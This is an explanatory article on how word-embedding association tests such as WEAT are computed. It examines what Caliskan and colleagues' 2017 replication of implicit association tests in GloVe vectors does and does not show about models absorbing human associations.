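# Word-embedding association tests as evidence that models absorb human associations

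## What do implicit association tests and word embeddings record?

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A computer calculates the numbers from the contexts where the word appears in a large body of text, so words with similar uses get similar numbers. Researchers use association tests on these vectors to measure, for instance, whether flower names are closer to pleasant words than insect names are. They modeled these tests on the implicit association test (IAT), a timed sorting task that psychologists have used since 1998 to infer the strength of people's associations from differences in response speed.

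In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan took word lists from published implicit association tests (IATs) and found the same associations in word vectors learned from web text alone. Some were harmless preferences and some were stereotypes about race and gender. How far this shows that the model has absorbed people's mental associations depends on what the two methods record. An IAT records how quickly people press keys, while word embeddings summarise which words tend to appear near each other.

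### The implicit association test

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced the IAT with a thought experiment. A person says "hello" to male faces and male names, and "goodbye" to female faces and female names, as fast as possible, which is easy. Then the rule for names flips, so that "hello" goes with male faces and female names. Sorting only faces or only names is still easy, but sorting a mix of both becomes hard because the same response now covers things the person does not associate. The slowdown measures how strongly the person associates faces and names of the same gender.

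The first IAT compared flowers with insects. The words for flowers and insects are the target words, which name the concepts being compared. The attribute words name the qualities on which the test compares them, here pleasant and unpleasant. Project Implicit (2025), the organisation behind the online IATs, illustrates the task with seven words in each category. The flowers include *orchid*, *tulip* and *daisy*, the insects *flea*, *wasp* and *moth*, the pleasant words *gentle* and *smile*, and the unpleasant words *poison* and *vomit*. The words appear one at a time in the middle of a screen, and the participant sorts each with a left or right key.

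A standard test has seven blocks of trials. The usual block lengths below come from *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021). The sides shown are an example, since experimenters vary the starting positions between participants.

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | flowers | insects |
| 2 | 20 | pleasant | unpleasant |
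| 3 | 20 | flowers, pleasant | insects, unpleasant |
| 4 | 40 | flowers, pleasant | insects, unpleasant |
| 5 | 30 | insects | flowers |
| 6 | 20 | insects, pleasant | flowers, unpleasant |
| 7 | 40 | insects, pleasant | flowers, unpleasant |

In the combined blocks (3, 4, 6 and 7), target words and attribute words alternate. Block 5 is longer than block 1 because participants have to unlearn which side each category was on. The extra practice usually keeps the effect of pairing order small, though it can be large. In the 1998 experiment, the average slowdown was 223 milliseconds when the easier pairing came first and 129 when it came second.

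The participant never gives an opinion. *Daisy* is a flower whether or not the participant likes daisies, and a wrong key brings up a red X. Response time is measured from when the word appears to the correct key press, so it includes the time taken to correct a mistake. If people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, researchers infer an implicit preference for flowers relative to insects. Because the preference is relative, someone who loves flowers and is indifferent to insects could get the same score as someone who is indifferent to flowers and loathes insects.

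Among the 32 students in the 1998 experiment, the slowdown for flowers and insects averaged 166.8 milliseconds. But differences in raw milliseconds tend to be larger for people who respond slowly in general, whatever their associations. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, compared scoring methods on thousands of online tests covering four topics. Under the older methods, the average correlation between scores and a person's general slowness was between 0.16 and 0.30. Under the versions of the D score method they recommended, the correlation was never above 0.05.

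The D score divides each person's time difference by the spread of that same person's response times. The scorer first discards any response slower than 10 seconds, and drops participants who gave more than a tenth of their responses in under 300 milliseconds (they are probably hitting keys without reading). Writing M for the mean response time in a block and SD for the standard deviation of all the times in a pair of blocks taken together, the score is then:

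D = ½ × [ (M₆ − M₃) / SD₃,₆ + (M₇ − M₄) / SD₄,₇ ]

Suppose a participant averages 800 milliseconds in block 3 and 980 in block 6, with a standard deviation of 360 over both blocks. The difference divided by the standard deviation is 180/360 = 0.50. If blocks 4 and 7 average 720 and 840 with a standard deviation of 300, the second quotient is 0.40, and D is the average of the two, 0.45. A participant who took twice as long on every trial would also score 0.45, provided no response passed the ten-second limit. Because the standard deviation is calculated over both blocks, a larger difference between their averages also increases the standard deviation, which keeps D between −2 and 2.

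D is different from Cohen's d, the effect size that the 1998 paper reported before the D score existed. For flowers and insects, d was 1.35. This is the average time difference across the 32 students, measured on a logarithmic scale, divided by how much that difference varied from student to student. A larger d can therefore reflect a more uniform effect across the group, whereas D divides one person's time difference by the variation in that person's own response times. Studies can average D over a group, and the group result is the relevant one for comparisons with text. Reliability, or how consistent a measure is when repeated, is modest for individuals. Greenwald and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.50 between two sittings over 58 studies, which they consider adequate for comparing groups but too low for diagnosing an individual. Psychologists also disagree about what the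 time difference reflects in the mind.

### How counts of neighbouring words become vectors

Word embeddings are based on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Turney and Pantel (2010), in *From Frequency to Meaning*, trace the hypothesis to linguists of the 1950s, including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth. Firth wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps."

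The direct way to put this to work is to count. A program goes through a body of text and records, for every word, how often each other word turns up within a few places of it. The result is a large table with a row for each word and a column for each context word. Raw counts make poor vectors, because words like *the* turn up next to everything. What matters is whether two words occur together more often than their separate frequencies would lead one to expect, and pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures exactly that:

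PMI(word, context) = log [ p(word, context) / ( p(word) × p(context) ) ]

A toy text might yield 10,000 pairs of a word and a neighbour. *Rose* is the word in 100 of them, *fragrant* is the neighbour in 50, and the two occur together in 10. The count expected by chance is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.5, so the pair is 20 times as common as expected, and its PMI (with logarithms to base 2) is about 4.3. If *the* is the neighbour in 2,000 pairs and occurs with *rose* in 22, that is more than twice the count for *fragrant*, but the expected count is 20, so the PMI is only about 0.14. Pairs that are rarer than expected by chance get negative values, which many researchers set to zero in a variant called positive PMI.

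PMI is well known for overrating rare events. If two words each occur only once in the toy text, and happen to occur together, their PMI is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3. That single chance pairing scores three times as high as "fragrant" and "rose" do after occurring together ten times. Some corrections shrink scores based on very few counts, but the example shows how a word's frequency can affect what looks like a measure of meaning.

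After this weighting, each row of the table is already a vector, but an unwieldy one, with a number for every context word in the vocabulary and nearly all of them zero. Truncated singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, compresses the rows to fewer dimensions while staying as close as possible to the original table. Compression can also bring together words whose contexts are similar but not identical. Turney and Pantel cite a 2003 vector model that, without a dictionary, correctly answered 92.5% of the multiple-choice synonym questions from an English-language test, compared with an average of 64.5% for people.

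Word2vec, released in 2013, produces short vectors by prediction instead. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* (Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this kind of training with a news headline about the arrest of 128 illegal [blank] in California. *Immigrants*, *refugees* and *foreigners* would all fit the gap. The program starts with arbitrary numbers for every word, uses them to score the candidates, and then adjusts them slightly so that the actual word (*immigrants*) would have scored higher. It repeats this through millions of documents. Words that fit the same gaps are adjusted in similar ways and end up with similar vectors. Another version of Word2vec predicts the neighbouring words from the word itself.

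GloVe, from 2014, goes back to using the table of co-occurrence counts. Training adjusts the vectors so that the product of two of them (multiplied entry by entry, then summed), plus a constant for each word, roughly equals the logarithm of how often the two words co-occur. The constants can account for some words being common everywhere. The vectors then have to account for something close to PMI, so the newer methods have more in common with the counting methods than their descriptions suggest.

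Caliskan and colleagues used ready-made GloVe vectors built from a web crawl of 840 billion tokens (roughly, words). Each of the 2.2 million different tokens had a vector of 300 numbers, derived from the words that appeared with it in a 10-word window. They preferred these vectors to raw co-occurrence figures partly because the raw figures had given much weaker results in earlier pilot work. GloVe embeddings are static, meaning that a word has the same vector in every sentence. The flower *rose* and the past tense of *rise* therefore share a vector, although capitalized *Rose* has its own.

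### Closeness without contact

To compare two vectors, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors x and y,

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (length of x × length of y)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the vectors' lengths helps because in count-based models a frequent word has a longer vector than a rare one, even if the two are synonyms.

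Two words can have a high cosine without ever appearing in the same sentence, because the measure compares the contexts they appear in. Suppose there are only three context words, *garden*, *bouquet* and *sting*, and the PMI values are (3, 4, 0) for *rose*, (4, 3, 0) for *tulip* and (1, 0, 5) for *wasp*. The cosine of *rose* and *tulip* is 24/25, or 0.96, while the cosine of *rose* and *wasp* is about 0.12. Bryson gave an everyday example when answering questions about the 2017 paper. The sentence "I need to go home and feed my" can continue with *cat* or *dog*, but not with *justice*.

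Cosine mainly reflects whether two words have similar neighbours, as *doctor* and *nurse* do. In everyday speech, "association" also covers words that often appear near each other, such as *bee* and *honey*. Opposites such as *hot* and *cold* should have fairly close vectors, because both describe temperature and turn up in much the same places. Durrheim and colleagues gloss a cosine of −1 as opposite meaning, which is misleading about words, although the vectors do point in opposite directions. *Pleasant* and *unpleasant* should also be close, so a high cosine between *tulip* and *pleasant* means little until one subtracts the cosine between *tulip* and *unpleasant*. The word embedding association test (WEAT) builds on that subtraction.

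WEAT is therefore a relative measure, like the IAT. It uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time, and in Bryson's account the embedding takes the place of the people who take the test. One important difference is that a group IAT result draws on many people with different histories, whereas a set of vectors is a single object derived from the writing of many authors. The variation in a WEAT score is therefore between words rather than between people.

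### Three claims about models and people

When a set of vectors passes an association test, writers describe the result as anything from "text contains traces of bias" to "the model thinks as we do". They are making at least three separate claims, and evidence for a weaker claim is not enough to support a stronger one.

The most modest claim is that text carries recoverable traces of human associations. Supporting it requires showing that vectors learned only from text separate flowers from insects in the same direction as people do, and by more than a random regrouping of the same words would. The researcher should not choose the word lists by trial and error, and the result should hold when the lists or training text change, since an accident of word frequency could otherwise be mistaken for a trace. The claim requires no assumption about minds. Caliskan and colleagues wrote of "recoverable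 and accurate imprints". *Recoverable* fits this claim well, but *accurate* suggests a stronger one.

That stronger claim is that the strengths of association in a model match those in people. Getting the direction right on ten topics is weak evidence for it if people have strong associations on all ten, because almost any sensible measure would do the same. Testing the claim requires including topics on which people's associations are weak, absent or reversed, and checking whether the model's scores rise and fall with them. Caliskan and colleagues reported their effect sizes alongside the human ones but warned that the two were not directly comparable, because the "subjects" in their calculation were words rather than people. Correlating scores across topics avoids that problem, but noise lowers the correlation. A measure with a reliability of 0.50 cannot be expected to correlate with anything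 at more than about 0.71 (the square root of 0.50), so a middling correlation may reflect either a poor match or an unreliable measure. Averaging over many people raises this limit.

The most ambitious claim is that models and people organise concepts in the same way. Matching scores cannot establish this, because a score discards most of the information about how the concepts are arranged. If *tulip* has a cosine of 0.30 with the pleasant words and 0.20 with the unpleasant ones, the difference is 0.10, the same as if the cosines were 0.10 and zero. Quite different arrangements of flowers, insects and other concepts can therefore match on every test run so far. Evidence for the claim would have to come from comparing the arrangements themselves. For example, 50 concepts form 1,225 pairs, and researchers can check whether the pairs that people judge similar are also close together in the model.

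Even a good fit would not show how the arrangement behaves when something changes. A person who learns that oleander is poisonous may become warier of other garden shrubs. If a model shares the person's organisation, new text about oleander should shift the vectors of neighbouring words in a similar pattern. Turney and Pantel report that some cognitive scientists regard vector models built from word counts as plausible models of some aspects of human cognition. That claim is about organisation, so it needs evidence of how the models respond to such changes.

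## How is the word embedding association test computed?

The word embedding association test (WEAT) takes two lists of target words and two lists of attribute words, and produces an effect size and a p-value. Caliskan and colleagues used lists because most words have several meanings, which makes the cosine between any two words a noisy measure of how closely two concepts are associated. Their target lists of flowers and insects had 25 words each, as did their attribute lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. The test therefore reduces 2,500 cosines (50 target words times 50 attribute words) to one effect size.

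### Scoring a single word

The first step gives every target word a score. For a word w, a list A of pleasant words and a list B of unpleasant words,

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive score means w is closer, on average, to the pleasant words. The example below uses two flowers and two insects with invented cosines.

| Word | Mean cosine with pleasant words | Mean cosine with unpleasant words | Score |
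| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rose | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| tulip | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| wasp | 0.12 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| moth | 0.15 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) shows that the score also has a geometric meaning. Once every vector is scaled to length 1, a line can be drawn from the average of the unpleasant vectors to the average of the pleasant ones. The score is how far the word's vector points along that line, multiplied by the line's length. Two words with the same score can have little else in common, because the score measures only one direction in a space of 300 dimensions.

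No word can score higher than the distance between the pleasant and unpleasant averages, so if those averages lie close together in an embedding, every score in it will be small. A score of 0.10 may therefore be large in one embedding and ordinary in another.

### From word scores to an effect size

The test statistic adds up the scores in each target list and subtracts one total from the other. With X for the flowers and Y for the insects,

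s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over all x in X − sum of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y

In the example, the flowers total 0.36 and the insects −0.12, so the statistic is 0.48. Because the formula uses totals, the two target lists must be the same length. Otherwise, adding a third flower with an ordinary score would raise the statistic even though flower words were no more closely associated with pleasant words on average. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023), which applies the test to many languages, uses a modified statistic that allows unequal lists.

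The effect size uses averages, and divides their difference by the standard deviation of all the target words' scores:

d = [ mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y ] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all w in X and Y

The flowers average 0.18 and the insects −0.06, a difference of 0.24. The average of all four scores is 0.06, and the scores differ from it by 0.14, 0.10, −0.16 and −0.08. The squares of these deviations add up to 0.0616. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives the population standard deviation, 0.124. The effect size is the difference divided by this standard deviation, 0.24/0.124, or about 1.93.

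The sample standard deviation divides by three instead of four, which brings the effect size down to 1.67. Caliskan and colleagues write "std-dev" in their formula without specifying which version. For their 50 flowers and insects, the choice changes the result by about 1%, but it matters for very short lists.

### The permutation test

The p-value is meant to show whether the difference between flowers and insects could easily have come from an arbitrary grouping of the words. A program pools the target words, divides the pool into two equal lists in every possible way, and recalculates the statistic each time. The attribute lists stay as they are. In the formula,

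p = Pr[ s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > s(X, Y, A, B) ]

where Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the two lists in one of these divisions. The p-value is the share of divisions with a larger statistic than the real one. Four words allow only six.

| First list | Second list | Statistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| rose, tulip | wasp, moth | 0.48 |
| rose, moth | tulip, wasp | 0.12 |
| tulip, moth | rose, wasp | 0.04 |
| rose, wasp | tulip, moth | −0.04 |
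| tulip, wasp | rose, moth | −0.12 |
| wasp, moth | rose, tulip | −0.48 |

No division gives a larger test statistic than the real one, so the formula gives a p-value of zero. This is misleading because a random division would match the real grouping one time in six. Counting ties gives a p-value of 1/6, or about 0.17, which is the lowest possible with two words per list. Three words per list allow 20 divisions and a minimum p-value of 0.05, and eight allow 12,870 divisions.

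With 25 words per list, there are about 126 trillion divisions, too many to go through, so researchers can use a random sample instead. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020), for example, describes shuffling the pooled words 100,000 times. The test is one-sided, so a strong association in the opposite direction gives a negative effect size and a p-value close to 1. *Global Voices, Local Biases* treats such a result as significant with the target lists swapped if the p-value is above 0.95.

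Caliskan and colleagues describe the test in words that do not match their formula. In words, they randomly permute the attribute words and count differences equal to or greater than the observed one. In the formula, they regroup the target words and count only greater differences. Regrouping the targets checks whether it matters which words are flowers and which are insects, while regrouping the attributes checks whether it matters which words are pleasant. The formula fits their stated null hypothesis, that the two target sets do not differ in relative similarity to the attributes. Schröder and colleagues also regroup the targets when they define the test.

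Even with the right formula, two coherent categories, such as flowers and insects, can produce a low p-value on attributes that have little to do with either. Insect names share many contexts, so their vectors are similar and their scores tend to cluster on almost any scale, whether the attribute words concern pleasantness, size or wetness. A random division mixes flowers with insects, which tends to bring the two groups' average scores closer together. One remedy is to compare the result with results for neutral words. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) say in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* that many studies fail to do this.

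### The size of the scores drops out

Dividing all four scores in the example by ten gives 0.020, 0.016, −0.010 and −0.002. The difference between the averages falls from 0.24 to 0.024, but the standard deviation falls by the same factor, so the effect size is still 1.93. The p-value does not change either, because every statistic in the table shrinks equally. This is useful for comparing embeddings whose scores are on different scales, but it also means that tiny differences in cosine can produce a large effect size.

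Adding the same amount to every score does not change the effect size either. If each word in the example scored 0.12 higher, *wasp* would score 0.02 and *moth* 0.10, and all four words would be closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. The effect size would still be 1.93. A positive result for flowers against insects therefore does not show that insects are closer to the unpleasant words than to the pleasant ones.

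The effect size also has a ceiling, which follows from splitting the variance of the scores into two parts. Call the difference between the two list averages Δ. When the lists are equally long, the overall average lies halfway between them, so each list average is Δ/2 away from it. The population variance of all the scores is then

σ² = V + (Δ/2)²

where V is the average of the variances within the two lists. The second term is the variance between the lists. Since the effect size is Δ/σ, its square is

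d² = Δ² / σ² = 4 × (Δ/2)² / σ²

The fraction on the right is the share of the total variance that comes from the difference between the lists' means. It is at most 1, so d² is at most 4 and d lies between −2 and 2. In the example, V is 0.0010 and (Δ/2)² is 0.0144, so the total variance is 0.0154. The difference between the means accounts for about 93.5% of it, and twice the square root of 0.935 is 1.93, the same d as before.

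The effect size can reach 2 only if all the flowers have one score and all the insects another. Schröder and colleagues prove the same limit in a different way. The limit is slightly lower with the sample standard deviation, at 1.73 for four words and 1.98 for fifty. It is higher when the lists differ in length, so lists of 10 and 40 words could reach 2.5. The IAT's D score has the same limits for much the same reason.

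The effect size therefore measures how cleanly the scores separate into two groups, relative to their overall spread. If both flowers scored 0.02 and both insects 0.01, the effect size would be 2. If the flowers scored 0.50 and 0.10 and the insects −0.10 and −0.50, it would be only 1.66, although the average difference is 60 times as large and the lowest flower score is 0.20 above the highest insect score.

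Schröder and colleagues found something similar with real vectors when they compared stereotypically male and female job titles in DistilBERT, a small language model. Of the two selections of titles they used, the one that separated the male and female jobs more clearly had the lower effect size. They conclude that WEAT is useful for confirming that an association exists but not for measuring its size.

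The extreme case is a test with one word in each target list. The scores can't vary within a list, so the effect size has to be 2 or −2 (unless the two scores are equal, in which case the formula divides by zero). Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, compared *dog* with *cat* on the attributes *womanly* and *manly*. The test statistic was 0.001, the effect size was 2.0 and the p-value was 0.0. Two target words can be divided in only two ways, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5. A serious test would use longer lists, but the example shows how little the effect size depends on the size of the underlying difference.

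### Averages of averages

The program averages each target word's cosines before it computes the standard deviation. Averaging cancels out much of the variation between individual cosines, which makes the denominator smaller and the effect size larger. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak argue that this creates false confidence. To show this, they simulated tests with eight words in every list and drew all the cosines at random from one normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.08. They picked out an unusual grouping with an effect size of 1.27. A plot of its individual cosines showed a few outliers but no clear sign that one target list was closer to either set of attributes.

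They then report that about 38% of 10,000 simulated tests had effect sizes at least as extreme. This is hard to reconcile with the formula. Their set-up gives 16 independent scores with the same distribution, and by an ordinary t-test calculation, less than 1% of such samples would have an effect size of 1.27 or more in either direction. The permutation test should give such a result a similarly low p-value. So the simulation does not show that chance alone often produces large effect sizes.

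The averaging still distorts comparisons between tests. Suppose flowers score 0.05 higher than insects on average, and the only other variation is random scatter in the individual cosines, again with a standard deviation of 0.08. With eight words in each attribute list, the effect size should be about 1.06. With 25, more of the scatter cancels out and the effect size rises to about 1.48, even though the association is equally strong. Caliskan and colleagues used lists of eight attribute words for some topics and 25 for others, so a ranking of topics by effect size partly reflects the length of the lists.

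### Why the number is not a human Cohen's d

WEAT's effect size uses the same symbol, d, and looks similar to the Cohen's d that psychologists report for groups taking the IAT. However, the IAT figure is scaled by variation between people, and the WEAT figure by variation between words. For flowers and insects, Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.50 in word vectors, compared with 1.35 for the students in the 1998 experiment. Because the scales differ, the higher number does not show a stronger preference for flowers in the vectors than in the students.

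Replacing *moth* in the worked example with another insect that scores −0.10 raises the effect size from 1.93 to 1.99, although no person's attitude has changed. This is why Caliskan and colleagues warn against directly comparing effect sizes or p-values from the embedding test with those from tests of people.

The WEAT effect size is also calculated differently from the usual Cohen's d for two groups, which divides by the standard deviation within the groups and so has no upper limit. In the worked example, Cohen's d would be 0.24 divided by the square root of 0.0010, or about 7.6, while WEAT gives 1.93. A WEAT effect size of 1.50 corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 2.3. The difference is small for weak effects (0.80 becomes 0.87) and grows quickly as the WEAT effect size approaches its limit.

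Later researchers have often disregarded the warning. Toney-Wails and Caliskan (2020), in *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages*, call the effect size Cohen's d and count 0.80 or more, the conventional threshold for a large effect, as high. GESIS's *Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT)*, a beginners' tutorial, says readers can interpret the effect size in the same way as Cohen's d. The tutorial's R code reproduces Caliskan and colleagues' result for mathematics and the arts, 1.06 after rounding, so the disagreement is only about how to interpret the effect size.

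### The single-category test

WEAT always compares two target lists. To find out whether the word *rose* is itself closer to pleasant or unpleasant words, researchers use the single-category test, or SC-WEAT. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, give its effect size as

ES(w, A, B) = [ mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B ] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B

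A single word's effect size is its ordinary WEAT score divided by the standard deviation of its cosines with the attribute words. Suppose *rose* has cosines of 0.40 and 0.30 with two pleasant words, and 0.20 and 0.10 with two unpleasant words. The averages differ by 0.20, and the population standard deviation of the four cosines is 0.112, so the effect size is about 1.79. The variance argument applies here too, so the result lies between −2 and 2 when the attribute lists are equally long.

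A test with only one target word has no targets to regroup, so Toney-Wails and Caliskan calculate the p-value by regrouping the attribute words. The 2017 paper describes this procedure in prose for the original test. According to the 2022 paper, each attribute list should have at least eight words to represent its concept adequately.

The test is useful for surveying a whole vocabulary because a program can score any word without a second target for comparison. The score is still relative to the two attribute lists, so a word very close to both gets about the same score as a word unrelated to either. The test's name is also used in different ways. *Large scale analysis of gender bias and sexism in song lyrics* (2022) applies it to a test of one whole set of target words.

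### Comparing word scores with facts

Caliskan and colleagues' second test, the word embedding factual association test (WEFAT), checks whether the scores of many words follow a measurable fact about the world. For example, it can check whether the scores of occupation names follow the percentage of workers in each occupation who are women. WEFAT first calculates a standardised score for each occupation in the same way as the single-category test, with female and male words as the attributes. A linear regression then predicts the percentages from the scores. The null hypothesis is that the scores and percentages are unrelated.

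The 2017 paper uses s(w, A, B) for both this standardised score and the plain difference of averages in WEAT, so the formulas are easy to confuse. WEAT can succeed if all the flowers score about the same and all the insects score lower, whereas WEFAT requires the scores to rise with the percentages across the whole range of occupations. WEFAT therefore comes closer to testing whether an embedding reflects differences of degree. WEFAT's p-value applies to the relationship across occupations, so a significant result does not mean that the gender association of *carpenter* or *nurse* is significant by itself.

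### Relative norm difference

For their study of American texts from across the twentieth century, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, used a simpler measure, the relative norm difference. They first scaled all the word vectors to length 1. They then averaged the vectors of words such as *he* and *son* to represent men, and those of words such as *she* and *daughter* to represent women. The measure compares how far each neutral word, such as an occupation, lies from the two averages:

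relative norm difference = sum over all neutral words v of ( ‖v − v₁‖ − ‖v − v₂‖ )

Here v₁ and v₂ are the average vectors for the two groups, and ‖v − v₁‖ is the straight-line distance between v and v₁. If men are group one and women group two, a positive result means the neutral words are, on the whole, closer to the words for women.

This formula does not divide by a standard deviation, so the result keeps the size of the differences, which WEAT discards. However, it has no fixed range and grows with the number of words. The GESIS tutorial gets −6.34 for a list of 76 occupations in word2vec vectors trained on Google News. This is much larger in magnitude than a WEAT effect size because it is a sum over all 76 occupations. The average is about −0.08 per occupation, with the negative sign meaning closer to the male words.

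Using distance instead of cosine makes little difference to the pattern of results. Garg and colleagues found correlations above 0.95 in most cases between the two versions of their measure. But using distance can shift the zero point. The average of several unit vectors is shorter than 1 unless they all point the same way, and the more varied the words, the shorter it gets. Unless the researcher scales the averages back to length 1, a word with the same mean cosine to both groups will be nearer to the group with the shorter average. For example, if the averages have lengths of 0.6 and 0.7 and the word's mean cosine to each group is 0.1, the distances are 1.08 and 1.14. An offset like this shifts all the words by similar amounts, so it barely affects a correlation with employment figures, but it can make an evenly balanced occupation look male or female.

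## Which human associations did the tests recover from text?

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten word embedding association tests on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, and all ten gave the result they expected. Eight of the tests repeat published IATs. The other two use first names from a hiring experiment, so there is no IAT result to compare them with. The researchers used ready-made vectors, so they could not adjust the training to produce the associations. As a check, they repeated the tests with word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion words of Google News.

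In each row of the table, the first target list goes with the first attribute list. For example, flowers go with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. The numbers in brackets show how many words each list had in the GloVe tests. Effect sizes for people are Cohen's d, and the p-values are rounded up.

| Target words | Attribute words | People tested | Effect in people | Effect in GloVe | p in GloVe | Effect in word2vec |
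| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers / insects (25) | Pleasant / unpleasant (25) | 32 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments / weapons (25) | Pleasant / unpleasant (25) | 32 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.63 |
| European American / African American names (32) | Pleasant / unpleasant (25) | 26 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.58 |
| The same, with names from the hiring experiment (16) | Pleasant / unpleasant (25) | – | – | 1.50 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.24 |
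| The same, with names from the hiring experiment (16) | Pleasant / unpleasant (8) | – | – | 1.28 | 10⁻³ | 0.72 |
| Male / female names (8) | Career / family (8) | 39,000 | 0.72 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ | 1.89 |
| Mathematics / arts (8) | Male / female words (8) | 28,000 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.97 |
| Science / arts (8) | Male / female words (8) | 91 | 1.47 | 1.24 | 10⁻² | 1.24 |
| Mental / physical illness (6) | Temporary / permanent (7) | 135 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 10⁻² | 1.30 |
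| Young / old people's names (8) | Pleasant / unpleasant (8) | 43,000 | 1.42 | 1.21 | 10⁻² | −0.08 |

The word2vec check reproduced nine of the ten effects. It found no significant effect for young and old people's names (p = 0.57), although the IAT on age had found one of the largest effects in people. Caliskan and colleagues point out that this test uses few names and that they are rare in the news text. They describe the other nine effects as large, but two of them (0.58 and 0.72) are below 0.8, their paper's own threshold for a large effect.

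### What the word lists contain

The 1998 IAT on race used 50 names for each group. Caliskan and colleagues dropped 18 African American names that were too rare in the web text, then removed 18 European American names at random to keep the lists equal. The result covers only names that appear fairly often on the web.

The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan ran the hiring experiment. They answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the name, and résumés with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview invitation. Caliskan and colleagues argue that the associations they found in text help explain this difference. Their results fit that explanation but come from web text, so they are not direct evidence about the employers who made the decisions.

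The 25 unpleasant words in the race tests include *jail* and *poverty*. Reporting on inequality in the United States could bring African American names close to these words even if none of the writers disliked anyone. The shorter attribute lists consist mostly of general words for good and bad, such as *joy*, *wonderful*, *nasty* and *awful*. With these lists, the effect size in GloVe was still 1.28, so *jail* and *poverty* can't be the whole explanation. In word2vec, the effect size fell from 1.24 to 0.72, but shorter attribute lists tend to lower it anyway.

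A similar problem affects weapons, because the unpleasant list includes *kill*, *murder* and *assault*, which describe what weapons do. *Bomb* appears as a weapon in the second test and as an unpleasant word in the third.

The illness test is the hardest to interpret. Its six words for mental illness (*sad*, *hopeless*, *gloomy*, *tearful*, *miserable* and *depressed*) mostly describe moods, while the physical list includes *influenza*, *virus* and *cancer*. The permanent words include *chronic*, and the temporary words include *unstable*. "Chronic illness" and "mentally unstable" are stock phrases, so part of the effect may come from common phrasing rather than from beliefs about how long illnesses last.

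### Direction and strength

If each of the eight IATs had an even chance of matching in direction, all eight would match only one time in 256, so luck is a poor explanation for the GloVe results. These results are good evidence for the most modest claim, that text contains recoverable traces of human associations.

The tests are much weaker evidence about the strength of human associations. The association of male names with career and female names with family had the smallest effect size of the eight in people (0.72) and the largest in GloVe (1.81). Across the eight IATs, the human and GloVe effect sizes have a correlation of about −0.14. Leaving out the career test changes it to 0.53, so a correlation from eight points is weak evidence. The human samples also range from 26 people in a laboratory to 43,000 visitors to a website, and the GloVe effect sizes depend partly on the length of the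 word lists.

Testing whether associations match in strength requires many more topics. *Echoes of Culture* (2024) compares word embeddings with the attitudes of about 100,000 Americans on 55 topics, such as dogs and cats or love and money.

### What the choice of tests leaves out

Caliskan and colleagues stress that they replicated every IAT association they tested. They chose only IATs that concerned the attitudes of society in general, rather than those of a particular group, and that used lists of words rather than images. Both rules make sense because the vectors come from text alone, written by many people, but they also made replication more likely.

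All eight IATs had found a clear effect in people, with the smallest at 0.72, so the tests could not show whether the vectors also contain associations that people lack. The tests also left out the attitudes of particular groups, which are harder to recover. Supporters of two rival football clubs would probably each favour their own club on an IAT, and a single set of vectors could match at most one group. Attitudes usually tested with pictures, such as reactions to faces or body shapes, may also depend less on language.

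Caliskan and colleagues raise the possibility that all implicit human biases are reflected in the statistics of language. Even if the eight IATs had been a random sample, eight successes would be compatible, at the 95% level, with almost a third of all other IATs failing. They call for further research, including comparisons with other sources of information such as vision.

The ten tests have since become a standard benchmark. *RPAM* (2026), which proposes a way to measure associations in language models, uses all ten as a record of implicit associations observed in people, although two have no corresponding IAT result.

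### Can language alone pass on prejudice?

Caliskan and colleagues also argue that before researchers attribute a prejudiced decision to a person's explicit beliefs or to institutions, they should rule out the simpler explanation that the person is just reproducing statistical patterns absorbed while learning the language. They call this idea a null hypothesis and apply the same reasoning to attitudes that pass from one generation to the next. In *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines*, a Princeton CITP blog post about the 2016 draft of the paper, Narayanan conceded that such explanations are simplistic but said that was the point, because researchers should eliminate them before turning to more complex ones.

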